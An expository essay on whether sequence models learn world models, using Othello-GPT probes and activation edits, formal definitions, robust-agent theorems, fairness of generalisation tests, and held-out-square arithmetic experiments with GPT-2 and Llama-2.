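# Distribution shift as a test of learned world models: changing board size and restricting training regions

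## World models, training distributions and the Othello experiment

A sequence model is a neural network that learns to predict the next item, or token, in a sequence. Large language models are the best-known kind. During training, they assign a probability to every possible next word in a text, then adjust their parameters to make the actual next word more probable. The same method works on any sequence of symbols, including the moves of a board game or the turns of a taxi route.

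The sequences a network trains on usually come from a hidden process. A list of chess moves, for example, comes from a board and a set of rules, though neither appears in the list. A network that learns only from the list might form an internal representation of the board, or it might learn patterns that happen to predict well. In *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023), Kenneth Li described the second possibility as a long list of correlations that reflects no causal model of the process.

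The state of a process is everything about its past that matters for what can happen next, such as the current position in a game, and state tracking means working out the state from the sequence of moves. A world model is a network's internal representation of the state and rules of the process behind the data, which it uses to make predictions. A surface correlation is a regularity that holds in the training data but does not follow from the rules, such as the popularity of one opening among strong players. One way to tell whether a network has learned a world model or only surface correlations is to test it on data that could not have appeared in its training, such as games on a larger board or a part of the game that the experimenters left out.

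Much of the vocabulary for such tests comes from work on the board game Othello. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes this work as perhaps the most widely cited evidence that language models form world models.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players, Black and White, place discs on an 8×8 board that starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares. Black goes first. Every move must outflank at least one opposing disc, which the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* defines as placing a disc so that a row of opposing discs has one of the mover's discs at each end. The row can run horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and all the outflanked discs flip to the mover's colour. A player who cannot outflank any discs forfeits the turn, according to the documentation for KDE's computer version. When neither side can move, the player with more discs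 wins.

A transcript records only the sequence of squares played, such as E3, D3, C4, and omits the colours and the flips. A disc can change colour many times, sometimes because of a move at the far end of a line, so recovering the position requires tracking which discs flip after each move.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on these transcripts. They gave each of the 60 playable squares its own token (the four central squares are full from the start). A4 is token 4 and H6 is token 58, and nothing in the input indicates that A4 and B4 touch. Forfeited turns have no token, so the transcripts omit them.

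Othello-GPT is a transformer, the architecture behind GPT, with eight layers. After each layer, every move in the sequence has a vector of 512 numbers, called activations. Eight attention heads per layer carry information only from earlier moves to later ones. A transformer also needs a positional encoding, a signal that marks each token's place in the sequence. Designers either let the network learn one vector per position or compute the signal with a formula. A final step turns the last vector into a score for each of the 60 squares.

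Li and colleagues used two training sets. The championship set joins 7,605 and 132,921 games from two online archives, about 140,000 in all, and four fifths of them went into training. The synthetic set has 20 million training games and another 3.8 million for testing, all legal and otherwise random. For every step of every test game, they checked whether the network's highest-scoring next move was legal. The network trained on synthetic games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, the one trained on championship games 5.17%, and an untrained network 93.29%. (The measure is lenient in one respect: it looks at a single move per position and ignores whether the other legal moves also get high scores.)

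In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. All seven had error rates below 0.1% on the full synthetic set, so the result does not depend on one architecture. The amount of data also matters, since error rates were still between 8% and 17% with 2 million random games.

The error rate also depends on the kind of data. A GPT-2 model with no language pretraining made errors 5.6% of the time after training on roughly 120,000 championship games, but 13.6% of the time after training on 200,000 random ones, each tested on other games of the same kind. This is probably because human players repeat the same openings and shapes, so fewer patterns cover more of the test games. If so, a lower error rate can simply reflect less varied test games.

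When Yuan and Søgaard asked for two moves at a time, the error on the full synthetic set rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. They read this as a weakness in longer-term planning, but making a legal move requires no planning. Once the first move is legal, the second prediction is another one-step prediction from a legal game, so the error should be about double the single-step figure. The error beyond that may have more to do with how they generated the pairs than with anything the models failed to learn.

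### Reading the board and editing it

A network's legal moves reveal little about how it works internally, so Li and colleagues used probes to examine its activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations while the network itself stays fixed. These probes predicted whether a given square was black, white or empty. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector $x$ by a matrix of weights and turns the results into probabilities, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$. A nonlinear probe adds an extra layer, $\mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2x))$, so it can detect combinations of features that a weighted sum misses.

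That extra power is also a risk because a strong enough probe could compute the board by itself. As a control, Li and colleagues ran the same probes on a network with random weights. The table gives the lowest error across the eight layers in each case.

| Network | Top move illegal | Linear probe error | Nonlinear probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
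| Synthetic games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. A probe on the random network does better because the network's activations still carry some information about the moves, so the random network is the relevant baseline for the trained one. At the seventh layer, the nonlinear probe's error was 26.2% on the random network and 1.7% on the network trained on synthetic games. The linear probe hardly improved with training, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

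*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) overturned that conclusion by changing only the probe's labels. Using the same network trained on synthetic games, it trained a linear probe to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as high as 99.6%. This makes sense because the network predicts moves for both sides under the same rules. A direction in the activations that represents "mover's disc" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe for "black" finds the same feature with its sign reversed every other move. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by combining the feature with whose turn it is.

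A board that a probe can read might still play no part in choosing moves. The test for that is an intervention: an edit to the activations, made to see whether the output changes as the edited state requires. Li and colleagues picked a square, chose a new content for it, and adjusted the activations until the probe reported the altered board $B'$. Each adjustment was a step of gradient descent,

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

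where $p(x)$ is the probe's reading, $\mathcal{L}$ measures its distance from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. They repeated the edit layer by layer through the second half of the network, because later layers otherwise draw on information from before the edit.

If $B'$ allows $N$ legal moves, the network's $N$ highest-scoring moves should be exactly those. Over 1,000 positions, Li and colleagues counted an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves after the edit, against 2.68 when they did not edit the activations. (They also edited towards boards that no legal game can reach.) Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector per layer, with 0.10 errors on average. So the network uses this representation, at least in the positions these experiments covered.

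### Definitions of a world model

How significant this is depends on the definition of a world model, which researchers have not settled. Quanta Magazine traces the idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943 and reports that nobody agrees on the details, including how to detect one.

The definition that fits the Othello work most closely comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. They start from a world $W$ and an observation function $\alpha$ that turns it into data. The network first computes activations from the data, by a function $f_1$, and then an output from the activations, by a function $f_2$. The activations contain a world model $M$ if there are two simple functions, $\varphi$ from the world to $M$ and $g$ from the activations to $M$, such that

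$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha.$$

Under this definition, reading the activations gives the same answer as looking at the world. For Othello, $W$ is the game in progress, $\alpha$ writes the transcript, $M$ lists the contents of the 64 squares, and $g$ is the probe. Both functions must come from a class of simple functions fixed in advance, such as linear functions. Otherwise, $g$ could do all the computing, and the definition would be trivial to satisfy.

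They add conditions that rule out trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function computes $M$ directly from the input. In Othello, occupancy fails this condition because a playable square is occupied exactly when its token has already appeared, which a linear function of the input can compute. Only the colours therefore count as learned. The model is *emergent* if no simple function recovers $M$ from the output either, and it is *causal* if $M$ determines some aspect of the output, which the editing experiments test.

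This definition is based on a program's internals rather than its accuracy, so a program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a lookup table has no world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, evaluate world models by behaviour instead. They treat the world as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Their measures are based on a theorem that two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both.

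*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) offers a third definition, in which learning a world model means recovering the hidden variables that generated the data. In reinforcement learning, a world model usually includes the effects of actions as well as the current state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately exclude those effects, so a network could satisfy their definition without having a general procedure for flipping discs. This exclusion matters because changing the board size tests that procedure.

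### Training distributions and random splits

The training distribution is the process that produced the training examples, together with the probability it gives to each. Its support is the set of examples with a probability above zero. Two descriptions of Othello-GPT's training data illustrate the difference. Li and colleagues write that they sampled uniformly from the endpoints of the game tree, which would make every complete game equally likely. Nanda and colleagues describe a uniform choice among the legal moves at each turn, which would favour games where the players had few options. The two distributions differ, but both have all legal games as their support.

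A random split sets aside randomly chosen examples for testing. All the legal-move errors reported above come from random splits. Othello has far too many possible games to memorise, so nearly every test game is new to the network after the first few moves, and a network that only stored complete transcripts could not achieve an error of 0.01%. But the test games still come from the same distribution as the training games, with the same support and frequencies.

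An out-of-distribution test uses examples that have zero or almost zero probability under the training distribution. For example, if experimenters delete every game that opens at C5 from the training data, games that open at C5 are out-of-distribution. A connected part of the space of examples removed in this way is called a held-out region. Sequences longer than any in training are also out-of-distribution, and correct performance on them is called length generalisation.

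Distribution shift is a useful test because local heuristics can do very well on a random split. A local heuristic is a partial rule that gives the right answer for one pattern in one place, without relying on a general procedure. For example, a move is legal when a straight run of opposing discs lies between the chosen empty square and a disc of the mover's colour. On an 8×8 board, these runs can be listed as 960 patterns, one for each pairing of a playable square with another square on a shared line and at least one square in between. A network with these patterns and the right disc colours would never make an illegal move on that board, but the patterns would not cover lines that extend to a ninth column. The colours are harder to determine because they depend on the whole history of flips, but combining partial rules that are each right most of the time might still give a nearly perfect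 board.

Othello-GPT appears to use both a world model and simpler heuristics. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30 onwards, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete correct board. They suspect that simpler circuits suffice late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves in these late positions (0.112 errors on average, against 1.988 without an edit), so the network was still using it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also think the network has an internal world model and relies on a variety of brittle heuristics.

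A random split cannot distinguish a network that tracks the full board and applies a general rule from one with a large enough stock of local patterns, because both would have an error of about 0.01%. If $F$ is the set of positions where the network's top move is illegal, the test measures the probability of $F$ under the training distribution. An error of 0.01% means that random play rarely reaches $F$, but it does not show how often another source of positions would.

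## What an out-of-distribution result can prove in theory

An out-of-distribution test can separate hypotheses that a random split cannot, but many rules will still fit any finite set of games, and those rules can disagree about positions outside the set. This problem is called underdetermination.

### Many rules fit the same games

A game could be identical to Othello except in one midgame position, $p^*$, where one extra move is legal. If none of Othello-GPT's 20 million synthetic training games passes through $p^*$, random play produces those games with the same probability under either set of rules. The training data therefore give no reason to prefer Othello to the altered game. A random test set is unlikely to include $p^*$ either. If random play reaches $p^*$ once in a trillion games, the chance that any of 3.8 million test games reaches it is about 4 in a million.

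The same construction works for every position that never appears in the training games. If there are $k$ such positions and the rule can either stay the same or change in one way at each, then $2^k$ different rules fit the training games perfectly.

More random games would eventually reach $p^*$, because it is in the support of the training distribution. Other differences appear only outside the support, so no amount of data from the same source can reveal them. For example, a line on an 8×8 board has at most eight squares, and the mover's discs take up two of them, one at each end of the outflanked run, so the run can have at most six discs. "Outflank a run of any length" and "outflank a run of up to six discs" are therefore equivalent on this board. On a 10×10 board, they differ whenever a run has seven or eight discs.

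When several rules fit the training data, the rule a network learns depends on its architecture and training procedure, which make some rules easier to learn than others. Researchers call this inductive bias. An out-of-distribution test largely measures which rule that bias led the network to learn.

An observer of an agent's behaviour has the same problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for five equally common types of patient. In ordinary conditions, treatment 1 works for three of the types and treatment 0 for two. Then a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at a level that only two of the types have naturally. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree on every outcome before this change. In one, treatment 1 now works for 80% of patients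 and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 0 works for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. The AI's earlier behaviour fits both models, so an observer can't use it to predict which treatment the AI will choose after the change.

In this example, the earlier behaviour limits the advantage of treatment 1 in the AI's internal model to between −0.4 and 0.8. The range is this narrow because 40% of patients already had the blood pressure in question. If none had, the same formula would give a range from −1 to 1, which excludes nothing. An out-of-distribution test is close to this extreme, since its examples have almost no probability in training.

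### Four hypotheses about a network that plays well

A network that plays near-perfectly on familiar data might work in at least four ways. It might recall stored sequences and continue the closest match. It might combine local heuristics without computing the whole position. It might track the full board but apply separate rules to each square, learned from that square's examples. Or it might track the full board and apply one shared rule to every square.

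| Hypothesis | New games from the same source | Held-out combination of moves | Rarely used squares | Larger board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled sequences | Fails soon after the opening | Fails | Correct only in stored games | Fails |
| Local heuristics | Almost always correct | Errors where the partial rules conflict or leave a gap | More errors where examples are scarce | Correct at best on short lines far from the old edge |
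| Full board, separate rules | Correct | Correct if other games covered each square involved | Errors on squares with too few examples | No rules for new squares, and errors at the old edge |
| Full board, shared rule | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct if the network can take in the new squares |

Success on new games is evidence only against recall. A held-out combination can expose local heuristics, but the result depends heavily on which combination the experimenters choose, because a large set of heuristics might happen to cover it. The test on rarely used squares needs care in Othello, because most games fill nearly the whole board. Unless the experimenters thin out the training data, a square is rare only at unusual times, such as a corner in the first ten moves. A real network could also mix these methods, for instance by using a shared rule for short lines and separate rules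 along the edges.

A network with separate rules can still have a correct world model of the 8×8 game, even though the table lists separate rules as a failure on the larger board. This is quite plausible for Othello-GPT, which has to learn from different examples that A4 touches B4 and that G6 touches H6. If it learned exactly which discs every possible move flips, it would never make an illegal move, a probe could read the board, and edits to the board would change its moves correctly. It would then satisfy the definition of a world model that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed.

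If the old 8×8 board is placed in the middle of a 10×10 one, the 36 squares around it have no trained tokens, so the network cannot interpret or predict moves there. Some of its rules for the old squares are also wrong on the larger board. On an 8×8 board, a disc on A1 never flips, because A1 is a corner and no line runs through it. This follows from the rules of 8×8 Othello, so it is not a surface correlation. On the 10×10 board, the same square has neighbours on every side and its disc can flip. Failure on 10×10 would show that the network's knowledge is limited to the old board, but the network could still have a world model of that board.

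### Theorems that derive a world model from success

In control theory, Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) is usually summarised as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) note that the theorem shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, which could be a trivial function. They prove a more substantial result about agents that cope with distribution shift.

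They describe the world as a causal Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable $v_i$ has a probability that depends on its direct causes $\mathrm{pa}_i$, so that

$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_i P(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i).$$

An agent observes some of these variables, makes a decision and receives a payoff. A shift is a local intervention that replaces a variable's value $v_i$ with some function $f(v_i)$, for example by fixing it or adding a constant. A mixture applies several interventions, each with a set probability. The agent's regret is the expected payoff it loses compared with the best possible policy.

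The theorem has two main assumptions. The decision must not affect the variables that determine the payoff, which holds for prediction but not for steering a robot. The best policy must also depend on the distribution, so that at least two distributions call for different policies. Now suppose the agent learns which shift has occurred and has a regret of at most $\delta$ under every mixture of local interventions. For almost all worlds that satisfy the assumptions, its policies are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model $P'$ of everything upstream of the payoff, with

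$$|P'(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)-P(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)|\le\gamma(\delta).$$

The error $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero when $\delta=0$ and grows linearly for small $\delta$. If the agent is not optimal, the reconstruction may omit weak causal links. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned worlds, such as one where a variable affects the payoff's variance but never its average. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough for low regret.

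The proof finds the mixtures at which the best decision changes. For example, take an agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella without seeing the weather. Carrying it gains 1 in rain and loses 1 in dry weather, compared with leaving it at home. Let $p$ be the unknown probability of rain in winter. With probability $q$, an experimenter sets the season to winter, and otherwise forces the weather to be dry. The expected gain from carrying the umbrella is

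$$q(2p-1)-(1-q)=2pq-1,$$

so an optimal agent starts carrying it at $q=1/(2p)$. If the switch comes at $q=0.625$, then $p$ must be 0.8. The LessWrong post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains how the full proof repeats this step, first for the direct causes of the payoff, then for their causes, until it has covered every variable upstream.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related theorem about agents that pursue goals in a fixed environment. Action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with some probability $\theta$. The agent sees the whole state, and every state is reachable from every other. It receives goals with up to $n$ steps in sequence, and its chance of achieving each one is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat\theta$ of each such probability, and the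 square of the error is limited by

$$(\hat\theta-\theta)^2\le\frac{2\theta(1-\theta)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5, an agent with $n=101$ and $\delta=0.2$ gives an estimate within about 0.08. The method offers the agent a choice between two goals. Both require $n$ attempts at the same action in the same state, but one is met if $s'$ follows at most $r$ times and the other if it follows more than $r$ times. The value of $r$ at which the agent changes its choice gives the estimate of the probability.

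The assumption about failure rates may be stricter than necessary. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell at roughly the rate the theorem gives as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

They also prove that agents optimal only for immediate goals need no such model. The policies of these agents contain no information about the transition probabilities. Choosing one legal next move seems closer to this case than to pursuing a goal that takes a hundred steps, but the comparison is loose because Othello-GPT receives no goals and scores every square.

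### Limits and objections

Neither theorem applies directly to a next-token predictor tested on a few shifts. Richens and Everitt require low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every variable, whereas an experiment usually tests only a few. They expect robustness to fewer shifts to imply some causal knowledge, but they do not prove it.

Their second assumption also fails when the test is whether a move is legal. A transcript determines the board, which determines the legal moves. Always choosing a legal move is therefore optimal for every distribution of games, so the policy does not have to change when the distribution does. Richens and Everitt show that their assumption excludes any task where the agent observes everything the payoff depends on. The assumption could hold if the payoff depended on predicting a player's actual move, but the causal model would then also have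 to cover how people choose moves.

Richens and Everitt consider changes to the values of existing variables and leave out shifts that change the set of variables. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover enlarging the board from 8×8 to 10×10, which adds 36 squares, each a new variable.

The theorem about goals does not fit Othello either, because every move adds a disc, so an agent could never return to the same state for another attempt. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the requirement to see the whole state, but that requirement is not the obstacle here. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that all these theorems give the agent an explicit label for its task or environment and recover the world model by varying that label, whereas Othello-GPT receives only the moves so far.

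The LessWrong post similarly objects to the 2024 theorem that real agents have to detect a change through their senses, while the agent in the theorem receives the change as an input. One of the theorem's authors replied that adapting to an unknown shift is strictly harder than adapting to a known one, so any agent that manages it must also have learned a causal model. This answers the objection for agents that do adapt, but leaves open whether any particular network does.

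The post also objects, more convincingly, that the theorem is about behaviour, and the causal model that an experimenter reconstructs from an agent's policies may play no part in how the agent works. Economists can likewise derive a utility function from someone's consistent bets, even if that person never calculates utilities. The reconstruction also depends on which variables the experimenter chose to describe the world. Richens and colleagues accept much of this in their later paper, writing that their theorem proves a world model exists in the policy but not that the agent uses it for planning.

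Probes and interventions are therefore still necessary, but they have a related weakness. Richens and colleagues warn that intervention experiments can be circular, because assuming that an agent responds correctly to every edit is nearly the same as assuming it has a causal model. In the Othello work, Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues measured the responses, so the warning applies mainly to conclusions about edits that nobody tried. Richens and Everitt cite the edits to unreachable boards as a sign that Othello-GPT has something "much like a causal model". This is an analogy to their theorem, not an application of it, because the edits changed the network's activations and not its environment.

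### Inferences from success and from failure

Without a theorem that applies, experimenters have to weigh a few test results against the competing hypotheses. For a result $E$ and hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}\cdot\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

A low error on new games barely changes the relative odds of local heuristics, separate rules and a shared rule. Correct play on a 10×10 board would be strong evidence for a shared rule because it would be so unlikely under the other two hypotheses.

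Passing an out-of-distribution test is weaker evidence when a simple strategy could also pass. Late in an Othello game, for example, most empty squares are legal moves, so a network that chose any empty square would often be right. Running simple strategies on the same test shows how much evidence a pass provides. Even a strong result only covers the kind of shift that the experimenters tried, since the argument about $p^*$ also applies to test sets.

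A failure has more possible explanations. The network may have no world model, or it may have a correct one that is limited to the training board. It may have a general rule but be unable to process the new input. For example, a 10×10 game can last 96 moves, and a network that learned positional encodings from 60-move games has none for moves 61 to 96. The training data may also have contained too little information to determine the answer. Only the first explanation counts against a world model, so a failure is hard to interpret until experimenters have ruled out the others.

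### The fairness condition

A test is fair if the training data contain enough information to determine the answer. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) defines this condition formally. The paper describes a task as a tree in which each node applies a function to the results from the nodes below. A training set is fair if it includes every possible combination of inputs to each function. A simple learner that knows the tree and memorises what each function does will then solve the whole task.

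Their smallest example uses eight logical sentences of the form $A\Rightarrow uB$, where $A$ and $B$ are true or false and $u$ either negates $B$ or leaves it unchanged. Four sentences are enough for training: $T\Rightarrow F$, $T\Rightarrow\neg F$, $F\Rightarrow\neg T$ and $F\Rightarrow T$. Together they show the arrow with all four pairs of truth values and both versions of $u$ with both values of $B$, so a learner can work out the other four sentences. Without $F\Rightarrow\neg T$, it would never see the negation of "true" and could not determine the truth value of $T\Rightarrow\neg T$.

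Geiger and colleagues then built a fair test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, with more than $10^{26}$ possible examples. Standard neural networks still failed to generalise as required. Models designed around the structure of the task did well but not perfectly. Because the test was fair, the failures were due to the models rather than missing data.

Richens and Everitt derive a similar condition from their theorem. No method can guarantee low regret under the shifts they consider if the training data do not determine the relevant causal relations. For example, a correlation between symptoms and a disease does not by itself show which causes which.

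The definition by Geiger and colleagues has to be loosened for sequence models, because their simple learner is given the tree and the correct result at every node, while Othello-GPT is never given a board. Experimenters can instead choose a set $\mathcal{H}$ of rules they consider reasonable, and call a test question fair if every rule in $\mathcal{H}$ that fits the training data gives the same answer. If $\mathcal{H}$ includes every possible rule, no question outside the training data is fair, because an altered game like the one with $p^*$ always fits that data too. Experimenters therefore have to state their assumptions, such as that discs flip in the same way on every square.

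Sometimes the experimenters choose which answer counts as correct. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024) describes a test in which pairs of tokens called anchors stand for mappings. The experimenters hold out the pair (4, 3) and designate a target for it because, as the paper acknowledges, it has no natural one. A network that gives another answer has therefore not made a mistake about the training data.

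A small change to an Othello experiment can make a fair test unfair. If experimenters remove only the games that open at C5, other games still include later moves there. The test is then fair, assuming that legality depends on the current position and not on how the game began. If they remove every game with a move at C5, the remaining games fit both Othello and a game where C5 is permanently blocked, so a network that never plays there has learned a rule consistent with all its training data. Similarly, testing a network on a run of seven discs on a 10×10 board is fair only if the experimenters assume that the length of a run does not matter.

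## Experiments that remove a region from the training data

Li and colleagues ran a version of the C5 experiment on Othello-GPT. They generated another 20 million random games, none of which opened at C5, and trained a new network on them. (Some versions of the paper number the rows from the opposite end, so they call the missing opening C4.) The four possible openings are C5, D6, E3 and F4. The starting position looks the same after a half-turn or a reflection across either long diagonal, and these symmetries turn each opening into the others, so each leads to exactly a quarter of the game tree. The new network's top move was illegal 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original.

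It is unclear from the paper whether the test games all opened at C5 or came from the ordinary test set, where about a quarter would. The difference matters little, because even if every mistake in an ordinary test set occurred in the C5 games, the error rate on those games would be at most about 0.1%.

Either way, recall of stored sequences can't explain the result, because a game that opens at C5 differs from every training game at the first move. But the ordinary random split had already made recall implausible for most of the game. Othello has about 3 million legal sequences of nine moves and about 25 million of ten, so 20 million training games cover most nine-move openings but miss many ten-move ones. The skewed set mainly adds evidence about the first nine moves or so.

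The result from the skewed training set is much weaker evidence against local heuristics, because different orders of moves can reach the same board. For example, the sequences C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 lead to identical positions with White to move. Only the second can appear in the skewed training set, but every continuation of it is also a legal continuation of the first. Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that test games probably repeat boards from training. They reply that memorising boards rather than sequences would support their claim that the network represents the board. This is a fair reply to the suspicion that the network relies on recall, but it doesn't rule out local heuristics, which need only a few squares at a time.

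The skewed games still include moves at C5 after the opening, so the training data lacks only transcripts that begin with C5. The network handles these transcripts, which is a modest kind of generalisation, but a set of partial rules about lines and neighbours could handle them too. An experiment that tests for such rules has to remove the examples they depend on.

### Removing a square of sums

Removing a region is easier in arithmetic because similar questions lie next to each other on a grid. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, used a method they call leave-square-out. They listed all 10,000 sums $a+b$ with both numbers from 0 to 99, removed the 441 with both numbers from 40 to 60, trained on the rest, and tested on the missing square.

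The training data still contain every token. Each number from 40 to 60 appears with 79 different partners, and every sum in the square also appears outside it (50+50 is missing, but 30+70 is not). Hu and colleagues reasoned that a model that had learned addition (rule-based reasoning) should do almost as well inside the square as outside it, while a model that relied on similar examples (case-based reasoning) would fail where it had none.

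The experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, fine-tuned for 100 epochs (passes through the data). When a random 70% of the questions were used for training, the model reached 100% accuracy. When the square was removed, the model trained on over 95% of the questions but failed in the middle of the square. It still answered correctly near the square's edges, so a map of its accuracy shows a hole. The same hole appeared with addition in base 9, addition modulo 113, the formula $a+2b+3$, and a word problem about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits.

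GPT-2 answered every question correctly when the square's side was 10, where the centre is six steps from the nearest training example, and accuracy fell steadily as the side grew to 40. Three changes to the data failed to remove the hole: moving the square, extending the numbers to 500 while scaling up the square, and repeating the underrepresented numbers until all were equally frequent. GPT-2-medium, with 355 million parameters, generally did better on the larger squares but still had holes.

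A problem with the design is that the disappearance of the hole at side 10 fits an incomplete table of digits as well as it fits reliance on neighbours. Suppose a model adds column by column, using a memorised table for pairs of digits. A square that covers 40 to 60 removes every sum in which both numbers have a tens digit of 4 or 5, so the model would have no example of 4+4 in the tens column. Any square with a side of 20 or more removes at least one such pair completely, but the square from 45 to 55 removes none, since sums like 41+42 remain. The successes near the edges favour reliance on neighbours, because 40+40 lies on the boundary but needs the same missing pair of tens digits as 45+45.

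### Written steps and the carry

Hu and colleagues also trained the models to write out the addition digit by digit before giving the answer, a format known as a scratchpad. This greatly improved accuracy on squares with sides of 20 or more, and the hole where the models failed became a set of triangles bounded by the lines where a carry begins.

The sum 47+48 falls in a missing square. The model first computes $7+8=15$, so it writes 5 and carries 1. It then needs $4+4+1=9$. Since a carry only enters the tens column, this step requires two numbers in the forties, and all such pairs are in the missing square. The model has never seen the step and fails. It succeeds on 42+43 because there is no carry and the units column provides many examples of $4+4=8$. Similarly, it fails on 57+58 in the larger triangle because no training example adds 5 and 5 in the tens column and carries into the hundreds.

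Hu and colleagues conclude that the models recite steps from training and can't extend them. This seems right about the carry but slightly harsh overall. No training example has 4+4 in the tens column, with or without a carry, so the model must have reused a fact from the units column to answer 42+43 correctly. It therefore already shares a procedure between columns, but it lacks the more basic rule that a carry adds one to the sum of the digits.

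Whether 47+48 is a fair test depends on which rules count as reasonable. It is unfair under Geiger and colleagues' definition, because a learner that memorises each step has no entry for $4+4+1$. But the training data contain 96 of the 100 pairs of tens digits with a carry, and the carry adds one in all 96, so someone who understood carrying could easily fill in the other four.

Missing steps also don't explain why the models with a scratchpad made errors with a side of 10. The training data still had some examples of every step, including 20 of the 45 sums that use $4+4+1$, yet these models did worse than the models that answered directly. Perhaps 20 examples were too few among nearly 10,000.

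### Modular addition and the clock algorithm

Modular addition matters more for the question of general algorithms, because researchers had already found one inside small transformers. In addition modulo 59, the result wraps around after 58, like the hours on a clock. Hu and colleagues copied the set-up of Zhong and colleagues (2023), who had reported that such networks represent numbers as angles and add the angles. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $2\pi ka/59$, and each candidate answer $c$ receives a score such as

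$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{59}\right),$$

which is highest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 59. A network usually combines several frequencies.

This algorithm should handle a missing square, because it converts each number to an angle separately and every number in the square still appears with 42 different partners. Each number is a single token here, so the objection about pairs of digits does not apply.

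Hu and colleagues removed a 16-by-16 square of questions, about 8% of the total, and changed nothing else about the training. Training on a random 80% of the questions leads to 100% accuracy, but with the square removed, all five networks they trained got many of the missing questions wrong. Accuracy on those questions rose long after the networks had fitted the training data, a delayed generalisation known as grokking, but it stayed well below the accuracy on the training questions.

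The earlier networks may still have learned a general algorithm, because they were different networks, trained on random splits. The results with holes undermine the idea that this architecture finds the clock algorithm whenever it has enough examples, because their location also matters. Any experiment that removes a region measures what a training procedure learns from incomplete data, so it is only indirect evidence about a network trained on all of the data.

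### Larger models and the limits of the method

The results are less clear for larger models. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B from scratch on base-9 addition. It scored 30.2% in the missing square, compared with 92% on a random split. When they extended the numbers to 700, accuracy rose to 100% on the random split, but the model still made many errors in the square. In some of these errors, the model seems to rely on neighbours. It correctly gave 788 for 400+388 but answered 500 for 400+400. In base 9, 400 comes immediately after 388, so the correct answer is 800, one more than 788.

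When they fine-tuned the pretrained version of Llama-2-7B instead, the obvious hole disappeared, but accuracy dropped along certain diagonals inside and outside the square. They suggest that pretraining might have included similar sums, or that this model relied on examples other than the nearest ones. To test the influence of pretraining, they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that $1+8=10$ became $B+I=BA$, and the hole came back. A model with a rule for base-9 addition that worked with any symbols should have learned the new notation and solved the sums inside the square, so whatever helped before was probably specific to digits.

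The GPT-3.5 result is harder to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' conclusion. They removed a square with a side of 300 from base-9 sums with numbers below 700, or 18.5% of all the questions. The fine-tuned model scored 97.5% in the square, compared with 99.98% on a random split. Hu and colleagues count this gap as a small hole, and therefore as evidence of case-based reasoning. But the centre of the square is about 150 steps from the nearest training example, and GPT-2 had failed at a distance of about ten steps. Reliance on similar examples doesn't explain 97.5% accuracy at that distance well. It seems at least as likely that the model uses a mostly general procedure and makes occasional errors, although it may have learned the procedure in pretraining and not from the fine-tuning data.

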